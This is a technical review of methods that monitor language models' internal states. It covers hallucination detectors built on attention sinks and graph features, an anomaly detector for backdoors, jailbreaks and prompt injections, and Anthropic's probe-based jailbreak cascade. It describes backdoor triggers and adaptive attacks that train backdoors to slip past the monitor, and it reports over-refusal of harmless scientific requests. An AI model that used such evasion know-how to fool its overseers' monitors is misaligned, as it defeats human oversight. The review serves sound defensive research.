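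| Dataset | SinkProbe | Lookback Lens | LapEigvals | TOHA distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 0.81–0.85 | 0.82–0.84 | 0.78–0.83 | 0.80–0.85 |
| UMWP, mathematics with some unanswerable problems | 0.76–0.90 | 0.75–0.88 | 0.72–0.86 | 0.74–0.87 |
| HaluEvalQA, questions chosen to test hallucination | 0.85–0.89 | 0.83–0.88 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.84–0.88 |
| NQ-Open, factual questions | 0.76–0.82 | 0.74–0.82 | 0.74–0.82 | 0.75–0.82 |
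| TriviaQA, trivia | 0.84–0.88 | 0.81–0.87 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.83–0.87 |
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension | 0.76–0.80 | 0.77–0.78 | 0.75–0.79 | 0.76–0.79 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 0.76–0.82 | 0.74–0.80 | 0.75–0.81 | 0.76–0.81 |

SinkProbe had the highest score in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, with values from 0.757 to 0.896. Its lead over the next-best method was usually around 1%. Its largest lead was 4.9% and its largest deficit was 6.4%, both on UMWP.

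Leads of 1% are too small to establish that sink scores are better. On TruthfulQA, SinkProbe's results had standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.06 across the folds. Binkowski and colleagues also tried nine values of k and reported the best for each combination, which favored SinkProbe over Lookback Lens and TOHA because those methods have no such setting to tune. Differences in set-up can change scores by far more than 1%. The untrained LLM-Check score for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA was 0.53 in the LapEigvals study and 0.68 in the SinkProbe study, which sampled answers at a lower temperature and used a different model as judge. It is safer to conclude that sink scores work about as well as the other attention features and are simpler to calculate.

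The experiment doesn't show what information sinks add beyond the visible text, because all the competing methods use attention too. A comparison with answer length would be especially useful, since Gu and colleagues found that the share of heads with a sink tends to fall as texts get longer, and the probe could partly be detecting length. The SinkProbe researchers also removed answers that ran past 2,048 tokens or that the judge could not verify. These made up about a quarter of the answers from Llama 3.2 3B on NQ-Open, and a monitor in use would have to score such answers too.

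Bazarova and colleagues compared TOHA with other kinds of signal, including SelfCheckGPT, which generates a further answer and checks whether the two agree. With Llama 3.1 8B, SelfCheckGPT scored higher than TOHA on questions in a conversation (0.91 against 0.84) but lower on SQuAD (0.65 against 0.87). The uncertainty in the model's token probabilities, which takes almost no computation to measure, beat TOHA in some cases, such as one-sentence news summaries by Mistral 7B (0.71 against 0.66). Attention can therefore reveal errors that these methods miss, but no method was best in every test.

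### Which sinks carry the signal

To find the most useful features, Binkowski and colleagues retrained the logistic regression with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero. Performance stayed about the same with 1% to 4% of the features. The probe for Llama 3.2 3B kept 38 of 6,720 features on GSM8K, and the probe for Mistral-Nemo kept 510 of 12,800 on NQ-Open. The middle and final layers contributed most. Using fewer features would reduce the computation a monitor needs, but the counts alone don't establish whether the same heads matter on every dataset. Finding that they do would be better evidence of a general signal.

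The probe's weights also differ in sign across heads, so a stronger sink raises the predicted probability of a hallucination in some heads and lowers it in others. Strong sinks therefore do not always indicate a hallucination.

Binkowski and colleagues argue that the signal comes mainly from sinks with long value vectors, which can change many later hidden states. As evidence, they measured the length of the attention outputs at the tokens that mattered most to the probe. In Llama 3.2 3B, on GSM8K and NQ-Open, this length differed most between hallucinated and correct answers in the middle layers, where the probe's weights also peaked. Some other layers did not fit the pattern.

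This evidence is indirect, because an attention output combines the value vectors of many tokens and can be long even when the sink's own vector is short. The explanation also fits poorly with the highest-ranked sink, which gives a strong signal by itself but is usually the opening marker, whose value vectors are typically very short. For that token, a high sink score more plausibly means that the head was inactive. The copying heads in TOHA suggest how inactivity could be informative when an answer should come from a supplied text, but they don't explain the results on trivia, where the prompt contains no source to copy from.

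Because the signal is only correlational, Binkowski and colleagues suggest switching off heads, or penalising certain attention outputs in training, to see whether hallucinations become rarer. The test would have to change sinks gently to avoid a breakdown like the one Barbero and colleagues saw when they removed the opening marker.

### Use on other kinds of text

All of SinkProbe's reported scores come from training and testing on the same dataset. The closest evidence on transfer is in the earlier LapEigvals study, where Binkowski and colleagues trained a probe on one set of questions and tested it on another. Its accuracy fell about as much as that of the other attention methods, and every method transferred poorly to TruthfulQA. Because the eigenvalues are closely related to sink scores, SinkProbe will probably lose accuracy in the same way.

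TOHA seemed more stable when Bazarova and colleagues selected heads on one set of news summaries and tested on another, since the change was within the normal variation between runs. But detection was already weak on both sets, at 0.60 and 0.66 for Mistral 7B. Results were more encouraging on conversational questions, where TOHA's four strongest copying heads, chosen without hallucination labels, reached 0.89 for Llama 2 7B. They reached only 0.62 on longer answers to web search questions.

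Unusual input can also change sinks for reasons unrelated to truth. Gu and colleagues found that in Llama and Mistral models, the sink on the first token disappears when the text is one token repeated, because all the copies have the same hidden state and share the attention. Anyone using SinkProbe should therefore train it on labelled answers from their own application and test it on later data. The published scores suggest that SinkProbe is worth trying, but they don't predict how well it will work in a particular application.

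### Models built to have few sinks

A change in architecture could remove the signal altogether. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added a gate after the attention step:

gated output = attention output × sigmoid(X W)

X is the current token's hidden state after normalisation, and W is a learned matrix. The sigmoid function gives values between 0 and 1, which multiply the head's output entry by entry. If the values are near 0, the head adds almost nothing to the hidden state, whatever its attention weights are, so it no longer needs a sink to stay inactive.

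The gate reduced the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer from 83% to 4%. Developers still have good reasons to adopt the gate. It made training more stable and raised a 15-billion-parameter model's MMLU score from 58.8 to 60.8, while slowing the model by less than 2%.

SinkProbe can still run on a gated model, but its main feature would be far weaker, and none of the four models it was evaluated on has such a gate. The gate values might be a good replacement because they now control whether a head is active, but a monitor that uses them would need its own evaluation. Gated models could also help test whether strong sinks contribute to hallucination. If they do, a gated model should hallucinate less than an otherwise identical model without the gate. Qiu and colleagues trained such pairs but compared them on general benchmarks. Any difference in hallucination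 might not come from removing the sinks, because the gate also makes the network more expressive.

The Qwen3-Next models already include the gate, according to the conference version of *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, says this family, which includes Qwen3-Coder-Next, has one gated attention block every few layers and uses Gated DeltaNet, which has no attention weights, for most of the others. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 has 24 Gated DeltaNet layers and only 8 with attention, by the count in *dQwen3.5* (2026). SinkProbe would therefore have 8 layers to work with in that model, compared with all 32 in Llama 3.1 8B.

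*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that the developers of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next replaced the model's remaining full-attention layers with sparse attention late in pretraining. A small component scores blocks of earlier tokens, and each token attends only to the highest-scoring blocks and the most recent tokens. All other tokens get an attention weight of zero.

Because of these zeros, sink scores no longer correspond exactly to Laplacian eigenvalues. SinkProbe divides the total attention a token receives by the number of tokens that could attend to it, while LapEigvals divides by the number that actually did. With full attention, the two numbers are the same. But if only two of ten tokens attend to a token, each with a weight of 0.6, its average is 0.12 under SinkProbe and 0.6 under LapEigvals. In such a model, a low sink score may mean only that the selection step left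 the token out.

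## Monitoring a new model without labelled examples of its failures

SinkProbe, Lookback Lens and most other trained monitors learn from labelled failures of the model they monitor. When a new model replaces it, someone has to collect the new model's answers, mark the errors and retrain the monitor. Two methods from 2026 are designed to avoid this work. LEMON learns from the labelled failures of several models and then monitors a different one. Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting needs no examples of failures, because it learns the pattern of a model's hidden states on ordinary requests and flags requests whose hidden states depart from it.

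### Why monitors don't carry over

Bar-Shalom and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.04) between the lookback ratios of heads at the same position in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B at one hallucinated token. Both models were writing an overview of a restaurant from a structured record that showed it closed on Mondays, but both wrote that it was open from Monday to Sunday. At the token "Sunday", the ratio in layer 30, head 13 was close to its maximum in Llama and close to zero in Mistral.

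The result was similar for 104 words that both models hallucinated, where the correlation averaged 0.07 and reached at most 0.19. A classifier that learned one weight per head on Llama would therefore apply those weights to largely unrelated heads in Mistral.

### Reordering heads and layers

The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, because the attention output is the sum of what the heads contribute:

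output = A(1) V(1) W(1) + A(2) V(2) W(2) + … + A(H) V(H) W(H)

A(h) is the attention matrix of head h, V(h) holds its value vectors, and W(h) is its part of the output matrix. Swapping two heads, together with their parts of the output matrix, only changes the order in which their outputs are added. If one head adds (2, 1) to a token's hidden state and another adds (0, 3), the total is (2, 4) in either order. Where several query heads share a key and value head, as in Mistral 7B, each query head has to stay with its shared key and value head.

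Two copies of a model with their heads in different orders therefore behave identically, so a monitor should give them the same score. It is a further assumption that Llama and Mistral contain similar heads that are numbered differently. The proof doesn't establish this, and only results on new models can support it.

The order of layers matters because they run in sequence. If one layer doubles a number and the next adds 1, then 3 becomes 7, but in the reverse order it becomes 8. Layer numbers are still hard to compare across models, since layer 20 is much closer to the end of a 28-layer model than of a 40-layer one. Bar-Shalom and colleagues therefore treat shifts in the layer numbering as irrelevant, with the last layer wrapping around to the first. They acknowledge that this is a modelling assumption rather than an exact symmetry.

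### A token graph that ignores head order

LEMON builds on CHARM, a hallucination detector that Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*. CHARM represents a text as a graph in which each token is a node with an edge to every earlier token it attends to. Each edge carries the attention weights from all heads and layers (1,024 numbers for Llama-2-7B). Each node carries the token's attention to itself and, optionally, its hidden state. Dropping very small weights keeps the graph to a manageable size.

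CHARM then updates the nodes by message passing. For each edge, a small network computes a message from the two tokens' current vectors, the attention weights and a marker for whether the earlier token belongs to the prompt or the answer. For each token, CHARM adds up the messages from earlier tokens, and a second network combines the sum with the token's current vector.

One round of message passing is enough to reproduce the lookback ratio. The first network can use the marker to separate attention to the prompt from attention to the answer, so adding the messages gives a total for each. The second network can divide each total by the number of tokens and compute the ratio. Frasca and colleagues prove that CHARM can approximate the ratio to any precision if text length is bounded and no edges are missing. But CHARM receives the attention weights as a list in a fixed order, so it has the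 same difficulty with a new model as Lookback Lens does.

LEMON arranges the weights on each edge as a grid of layers by heads and processes it so that reordering heads within a layer can't change the score. The simpler of its two versions applies the same small network to every cell and averages the results. Suppose two heads have values of 0.9 and 0.1 in one model, and 0.1 and 0.9 in another. A linear classifier with weights of 1 and −1 would score the first model at 0.8 and the second at −0.8. If the shared network squares each value before averaging, both models score 0.41. Two heads with values of 0.5 would score 0.25, so the method still distinguishes an uneven pattern from an even one.

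This version has no information about which layer a head is in. The other version lets layers and heads exchange information while still ignoring head order.

LEMON also simplifies the graph by dropping attention weights below 0.1, merging the prompt into a single node and grouping the answer into windows of eight tokens. Each node receives the probability the model gave to its tokens. Information flows only from earlier to later tokens, so a window's score stays the same as the answer grows, and LEMON can score the answer while the model is still writing it.

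### LEMON's results on unseen models

Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested LEMON on each of six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, after training it on the other five. The tasks were summarising news, answering questions from supplied passages and describing businesses from structured records. The table gives ROC-AUC averaged over the tasks.

| Monitor | Average | Range over the six models |
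|---|---|---|
| LEMON, same network for every cell | 0.694 | 0.648–0.755 |
| LEMON, layers and heads exchange information | 0.678 | 0.636–0.738 |
| Token probability, no training | 0.598 | 0.523–0.676 |
| Lookback ratios | 0.515 | 0.488–0.543 |
| Hidden states, layer 24 | 0.514 | 0.493–0.529 |
| CHARM | 0.481 | 0.419–0.578 |

The monitors that depend on head positions or hidden-state coordinates did no better than guessing. Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested whether head order was the reason by replacing LEMON's special layers with ordinary ones and leaving the graph unchanged. The average fell to 0.587, which is good evidence that LEMON transfers because it ignores head order.

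Only about half of LEMON's lead over raw token probabilities in the table comes from attention, which adds about five points. The rest comes from learning to interpret the probabilities, since a monitor trained only on their sequence reached 0.645.

The labels are also imperfect. Humans labelled the answers of three of the models, and the language model Qwen2.5-32B labelled those of the other three. An audit of 90 examples found that Qwen often marked supported statements as hallucinations. LEMON averaged 0.73 on the models with human labels and 0.66 on the others, and label errors may explain part of the difference. Bar-Shalom and colleagues argue for LEMON because it needs less computation than a model that reads the text. They didn't compare the two, so they haven't shown that LEMON finds errors such a model would miss.

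A second test used ten more models, with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, and two sets of questions that the models answered from memory. LEMON averaged 0.677 and token probability 0.538, and the paper's headline gain of up to 14 points comes from this difference. Much of that gap comes from a weak baseline, since token probability was the only alternative in this test and scored close to chance. Each model also had at most 100 test answers. LEMON did well on two Pythia models (0.74 and 0.77), although its training included no models from that family, but on Phi-4-mini it scored 0.55, below token probability at 0.60.

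LEMON can also predict from the prompt alone whether a jailbreak, an attempt to get around a model's safety training, will succeed. It scored 0.65 on average, compared with 0.585 for a simple measure of attention to the system prompt. All the harmful requests carried the same nonsense suffix, so this result doesn't show how LEMON would handle other attacks. Together, the experiments cover six datasets and 16 models, all from 2023 to 2025. None of the models uses Gated DeltaNet layers in place of attention.

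LEMON is most useful before anyone has labelled the new model's answers. With ten labelled examples, a classifier trained on LEMON's internal features beat one trained on lookback ratios by 2.2 points, but with more examples the two performed about equally. Training on many models matters less than one might expect, since LEMON still averaged 0.669 when Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained it on a single model and tested it on the other five.

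### Stopping an answer early

Because LEMON scores each window as it appears, software can stop an answer when a hallucination becomes likely and show the user only the text before that point. In a question-answering test with Llama-2-13B, one threshold kept 90% of the text and cut the hallucination rate by more than 43%. It left 73% of the answers complete and truncated the rest.

On the same model, the simpler version of LEMON added 6% to generation time and the other version added 8%. The simpler version added 2.6 milliseconds per step, with 0.3 spent on LEMON's own network and the rest on extracting the attention weights and updating the graph. These figures come from a single example, so they are weak evidence about the overhead in a service that handles many requests at once.

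### Matching heads instead of ignoring their order

A more direct solution is to renumber the new model's heads to match those of a reference model. Bar-Shalom and colleagues pair layers at the same relative depth and compute each head's average lookback ratio. They then match the heads within each pair of layers to minimize the total difference between their averages. If the reference heads average 0.8 and 0.3 and the new heads average 0.35 and 0.75, keeping the order gives a total difference of 0.9. Swapping the new heads reduces it to 0.1.

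Matching raised the lookback classifier from 0.515 to 0.571, still far below LEMON. One weakness of matching is that two heads with the same average can do quite different things. Another is that it estimates the new model's averages from one test answer at a time. An operator could easily collect hundreds of unlabelled answers and get much better averages, but Bar-Shalom and colleagues didn't test this. LEMON also used token probabilities, which the matched classifier lacked, but it still scored 0.656 without them.

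### Transfer with hidden states

Hidden states are also hard to transfer between models, because each model has its own coordinates. Suppose one model represents two tokens as (3, 0) and (0, 4), and another represents them as (0, 3) and (−4, 0). A probe that uses the first coordinate gives different results in the two models, but the distance between the tokens is 5 in both. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) builds a detector around relations of this kind.

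CHORD cuts each hidden-state vector from selected tokens and layers into blocks. Every block becomes a node in a graph, and the edges describe how similar two blocks are and how far apart they are in the text, the network and the vector. Each training step holds out one of the source models, updates the detector on the others and favours updates that also help on the held-out model.

Deng and colleagues used eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families and always tested on a family left out of the detector's training. Over seven benchmarks, CHORD averaged 0.804. InterrogateLLM, which needs no training and checks whether the question can be reconstructed from the answer, averaged 0.715. Four ordinary trained detectors averaged 0.50 to 0.52. One of these, LapEigvals, uses attention instead of hidden states, so that change isn't enough to make a detector work across model families.

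CHORD's result is strong, but it does not rest on an exact symmetry. The blocks keep the original order of the vector's entries, and the network receives the blocks' contents as well as their relations, so its success depends on what it learns from the source models. The average fell to 0.708 without the relational attention and to 0.727 without the held-out training step, so neither part alone gives a clear advantage over InterrogateLLM.

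Deng and colleagues also tested on a new benchmark while keeping the model fixed. The ordinary detectors scored 0.64 to 0.68, which suggests that a new model is harder for them than a new kind of question. CHORD scored 0.78. The researchers caution that they didn't test a new model and a new benchmark together, a combination that would often occur in practice. LEMON's test on ten further models did change both, but its score of 0.677 isn't directly comparable with CHORD's because LEMON locates errors within an answer, while CHORD judges the whole answer.

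### Learning only what is normal

LEMON and CHORD still need labelled failures from some models. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, use only 200 ordinary requests. Their idea is that hidden states change in a regular way from layer to layer, and that an attack disturbs this pattern. At the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything, they calculate the change at each layer:

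δ(l) = h(l+1) − h(l)

The layer's score is the length of a vector that contains each entry of δ(l) minus its mean over the ordinary requests, divided by its standard deviation over those requests. If one entry is 0.5 above its mean with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another is 2 above its mean with a standard deviation of 2, the scaled deviations are 5 and 1, and the length is √26, or about 5.1. The smaller change dominates the score because its entry normally varies very little.

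The next step rescales each layer's score by its own mean and standard deviation. For a 32-layer model, this gives a vector z of 32 numbers, which the monitor combines into one:

D = √(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the layers' scores vary together on ordinary requests. If two layers' scores have a correlation of 0.9, they usually rise and fall together. D is about 2.1 when both scores are 2 standard deviations above average, but about 8.9 when one is 2 above and the other 2 below, because that combination is very rare.

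For 32 layers, Σ has 528 separate values, and 200 examples can't determine them all precisely. Inverting the matrix would magnify the errors. Min and colleagues therefore use Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which mixes the measured matrix with a simple one in which the layers vary independently. To set the threshold, they leave out each ordinary request in turn, recompute the matrix from the rest and score the omitted request. The threshold is the value that 10% of these scores exceed.

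### Results by type of failure

Min and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. One type of failure was the backdoor, a behaviour that an attacker has trained a model to show when the prompt contains a trigger. In one example, adding the words "Discussing OpenAI" to a question about databases made the model reply with an insult. The table gives the range across the four models.

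| Input | Share flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor triggers | 91–99% | 12–16% |
| Jailbreaks that assign the model an unrestricted persona | 92–100% | 13–22% |
| Jailbreaks with a nonsense suffix | 66–99% | 13–22% |
| Jailbreaks with softer role-play | 62–100% | 13–22% |
| Harmful requests without a jailbreak | 27–92% | 13–22% |
| Injected text instructions | 100% | 13–19% |
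| Injected code in an email | 100% | 14–15% |
| Injected code in a programming question | 43–100% | 13–19% |

The backdoor row includes two compromised models in which the monitor missed about 77% of triggers. Min and colleagues exclude both from their main averages because the models also misbehaved on clean requests. An operator who doesn't know whether a model is compromised couldn't exclude it for this reason.

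To simulate an attacker who knows the method, the researchers trained backdoors both to work and to keep D low. When the training pressure to keep D low was moderate, the monitor still caught every trigger in all three attacks tested. Under the strongest pressure, 76.5% of triggers evaded it in one attack, and 16.5% and 4% did in the other two. A version that monitored only one late layer failed under much weaker pressure, so combining all layers makes evasion harder.

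The method is almost useless for detecting hallucinations. On questions about common misconceptions, its ROC-AUC was 0.48 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. This makes sense because a question the model will answer wrongly needn't look unusual, and the score is computed before the model has written anything.

Doing without labelled attacks also worsens detection of other failures. On harmful requests without a jailbreak, the fingerprint method scored 0.647 with Llama 3 8B, while LLMScan, a detector trained on labelled attacks, scored 0.986. However, LLMScan needs 65 to 113 passes through the model for each prompt, while fingerprinting slows the model by less than 0.1%.

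### When an unusual request is harmless

A high D shows that a request differs from the 200 calibration examples, but not that it is harmful. Several results suggest that the score responds to unfamiliar content in general. For example, malicious code in an email always triggered the alarm. In programming questions, where code is normal, the same kind of attack was just as dangerous but triggered the alarm only 43% of the time with Llama 3 8B.

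The calibration data also has to match the application. Min and colleagues report that calibrating on a general set of instructions doesn't work for email or programming questions. A monitor calibrated on office email could therefore flag harmless requests once users start pasting code or writing in another language.

The false positive rates in the table don't measure this problem, because the harmless requests came from the same kind of data as the calibration examples. The injection test compared each document with and without an attack. Min and colleagues ruled out length as the explanation but didn't add harmless text that was equally unexpected. Many of the injected instructions were harmless in themselves, such as a request to answer in a cipher, which a user might make for fun. The published examples also begin with a label such as "ASSISTANT INSTRUCTION", which a simple text search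 would find.

The results for plain harmful requests are ambiguous in the same way. Monitoring Qwen2.5-14B's hidden states raised an alarm for 92% of them, and Min and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models distinguish harmful content better. But these requests may have covered subjects missing from the calibration set. Testing harmless questions about the same subjects, such as how to store explosives safely, would help separate the two explanations.

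Even on familiar requests, the false alarms are too frequent for automatic blocking. Min and colleagues replace the answer to every flagged request with a standard message, so at a false positive rate of 15%, about one in seven ordinary requests would get that message instead of an answer. Sending flagged requests to a second monitor that reads the text would be more practical, because that monitor would have to check only 15% of the traffic.

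## The hidden-state probe in Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers

A cascade screens every request with a monitor that uses little compute and sends the suspicious ones to a monitor that uses more. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built a cascade with a hidden-state probe as its first stage. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which is designed to stop jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Unlike the fingerprint method, the probe learns from labelled examples of harmful conversations.

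Constitutional Classifiers are named after a "constitution", Anthropic's written rules about permitted and forbidden content. A language model generates harmless and harmful training examples from these rules. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version, from 2025, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. But it increased compute by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

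### Costs and errors in a cascade

Cascades are older than language models. In 2001, Viola and Jones sped up object detection in images with a cheap first step that rejected most negative examples, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which also deals with the harder problem of long prompts. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a study that Anthropic published in 2025, give the cost of a two-stage system as

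total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

Here f is the share of harmless requests that the first stage passes on. The formula leaves out harmful requests because they are rare. Suppose a probe adds 0.1% to the main model's computation and a text classifier adds 25%. If the probe passes on 5.5% of requests, the cascade adds 0.1% + 0.055 × 25%, or about 1.5%.

The probe's threshold has to be low because the second stage never receives the attacks that the probe misses. If the probe flags 95 of 100 attacks, the cascade can stop at most 95, however good the text classifier is. A false positive from the probe only adds some computation, since the second stage can still clear the request.

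### Two studies from 2025

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested whether hidden states that the main model has already computed could replace a separate classifier. They trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to obtain information about biological weapons. The probes classified only the prompt, not the answer.

A probe's performance depended heavily on how it combined the tokens. One version averaged the hidden states of all tokens and scored the result. It did worse than the smallest text classifier in the study, which used 0.6% as much compute as the main model. Averaging can hide a short harmful passage. Suppose 20 tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 4 and the rest score −2. The overall score is −1.88, which corresponds to a 0.13 probability that the prompt is harmful.

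A second version turned each token's score into a probability and kept a moving average that gave half its weight to the newest token. In the example, this average peaks at 0.98. The probe performed better than a text classifier that used 2% as much compute as the main model, but worse than one that used 9%. Using the probe as the first stage of a cascade reduced compute more than tenfold with little loss of performance.

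The test included attacks that people had written against other models without knowing about the probes. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that probes could be less robust to attacks aimed directly at them, partly because probes depend on the model that the attacker is manipulating.

The probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) have a broader target. They detect conversations in which the model's answer could have serious consequences, such as those about medical or investment advice, using hidden states from layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers trained the probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on six quite different datasets, including medical transcripts.

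The average ROC-AUC was above 0.91, with about a millionth of the computation that a text monitor of similar quality needs. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best text monitor. Single words caused some errors. For example, a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors triggered the probe, but the same question without "emergency" did not.

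McKenzie and colleagues also built a cascade, which sends the cases closest to the median probe score to a text monitor and averages the probe's and monitor's scores. The cascade often matched the text monitor's performance with a half to a third of the compute. The median rule works in their experiment because half of the test cases are high-stakes, so the median lies near the boundary between high-stakes and low-stakes cases. On a service where one request in a thousand is harmful, the median request is ordinary, and the rule would escalate the wrong cases. Anthropic's cascade avoids this by escalating everything above a threshold.

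### From token scores to an alarm

The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* joins a token's activations from every layer into one long vector and scores it as any linear probe does. A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5 that the exchange is harmful. For a model with 46 layers and a width of 4,096, the vector has 188,416 entries, and scoring it takes about 377,000 operations per token. Even a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token. The probe produces a new score for every token that Claude writes, so the system can stop an answer partway through.

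Scores for single tokens are noisy. In training, the researchers therefore average the scores of the latest 16 tokens. In operation they use an exponential moving average, because it requires storing only one number:

new average = γ × current score + (1 − γ) × previous average

The table shows a shorter example with a window of four tokens, γ = 0.25 and an alarm threshold of 0. In both texts, the first three tokens score −3 and the fourth scores 5. After that, the token scores return to −3 in the first text and stay at 5 in the second.

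| Token | Single spike: score | Average of four | Moving average | Sustained: score | Average of four | Moving average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | −1 | −1 | 5 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | −3 | −1 | −1.5 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 6 | −3 | −1 | −1.9 | 5 | 3 | 1.6 |
| 7 | −3 | −1 | −2.2 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | −3 | −3 | −2.4 | 5 | 5 | 3.1 |

Without smoothing, both texts would trigger the alarm at token 4. With either kind of average, only the second text triggers it, at token 5. A longer window filters out larger spikes but delays the alarm more. With a 16-token window, the sustained scores would need seven tokens to push the average above 0. In the researchers' tests, windows of around 16 tokens worked best.

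### A loss that spares harmless openings

The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to score each token before the rest of the text exists. When a harmful exchange and a harmless one begin with the same innocent words, ordinary training would push the score for those words up in one case and down in the other. The probe would end up giving the opening a probability near 0.5, although nothing harmful has appeared yet.

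The January 2026 version of the paper solves this by giving each position t its own weight in the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

weight(t) = exp(z̄(t) / τ) / sum of exp(z̄ / τ) over all positions

Here z̄ is the smoothed score, and the researchers set τ to 1. The total loss is the weighted sum of the losses at all positions. A position's loss is ln(1 + e^(−z̄)) if the exchange is harmful and ln(1 + e^z̄) if it is harmless.

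Suppose an exchange has two positions, an opening with a smoothed score of −3 and a later passage with a score of 2. Their weights are 0.007 and 0.993.

| Label of the exchange | Loss at the opening | Loss at the later passage | Plain average | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.05 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.15 |
| Harmless | 0.05 | 2.13 | 1.09 | 2.11 |

If the exchange is harmful, the low score at the opening adds little to the loss, so training does little to raise it. Weighting also nearly doubles the penalty for the high score later if the exchange is harmless. This suits a monitor that works during generation, because a single alarm blocks the rest of the answer.

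### The probe on recorded attacks

The researchers trained a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts. None of the people who made these attempts had contributed to the training data. The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of the ordinary chatbot conversations in WildChat, a public dataset.

The attack success rate was about 1.4% when the probe used activations from all layers, and it rose consistently as the researchers used fewer layers. The probe did better than the smaller of two external text classifiers and almost as well as the larger one, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. Smoothing and the weighted loss each helped, and using both worked best.

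These results are for the probe alone, on a fixed set of attacks that nobody had designed to defeat it. The researchers also counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged the answer at any point, and they note that this may understate the attack success rate.

The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with several Anthropic co-authors, attributes such errors partly to the training objective. Its softmax weighting concentrates on a few high-scoring passages, so technical terms can dominate the score even when the conversation is harmless. Training on additional harmless examples from biology had not solved the problem.

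Their version averages the eight highest-scoring windows. For harmless exchanges, it also penalises scores that vary strongly between suspicious windows. At a false positive rate of 1%, this raised the detection rate by 36% relative to earlier probes of this type, even though the ROC-AUC was already 0.974. However, the eight windows may not be separate pieces of evidence. Windows overlap, so one extreme token affects 16 in a row and could account for all eight.

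He and colleagues also found that probes worked better on the outputs of the attention and feed-forward steps than on the hidden states themselves. They tested open Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, so the best input for a Claude probe could be different.

### What the probe adds to a text classifier

On the jailbreak attempts, the rank correlation between the probe's scores and the Haiku-based classifier's was lower than the correlation between the two external classifiers. The probe therefore tends to make different mistakes. Combining it with the Haiku-based classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two external classifiers. The researchers chose the best weights on the test set, which inflates the results, but equal weights did almost as well.

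This is good evidence that a probe can improve a text monitor, but weaker evidence that hidden states contain information a reader of the text could not find. The probe draws on a larger model than the text classifiers do, and two text classifiers with similar training are likely to make the same mistakes. The probe's training labels also came from a text classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. The probe's main advantage may be that it reuses a large model's processing of the text, which avoids running a second large model.

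Anthropic compares the signal to Claude's gut intuitions. The experiments don't test whether the signal affects what Claude does, because the researchers never changed the hidden states to see whether the answers would change.

### The whole cascade on production traffic

The final system protects Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe scores every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to the Haiku-based classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

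final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 1 and the classifier gives −2, the final score is −0.35, so the classifier can overrule a moderate alarm.

The researchers measured the system on real traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 in a shadow deployment, where it ran alongside the service without acting on its decisions. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the cascade would have refused 0.05% of all traffic.

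The table compares the final system with three earlier designs. An exchange classifier evaluates the prompt and answer together, while the previous generation judged them separately. Computation is shown relative to the previous generation. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Computation | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals |
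|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with the probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system needs about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier, but the probe accounts for only part of this reduction. The cascade of two text classifiers had already cut computation by a factor of 5.4. Using the probe as the first stage cut it by a further factor of 8.

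Refusals rose from 0.036% to 0.050% with the probe. Anthropic describes the new rate as an 87% drop, which is correct relative to the 0.38% it reported for the original system. The new rate is about a third lower than the 0.073% for the researchers' own version of that system.

The refusal rate only approximates the false positive rate, because some refusals were presumably justified and production traffic has no labels to identify them. It can also hide frequent wrong refusals in a small group of users. If 100 of every 100,000 requests come from biologists and the system wrongly refuses 20 of those requests, this adds only 0.02 percentage points to the overall rate.

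### Red-teaming results

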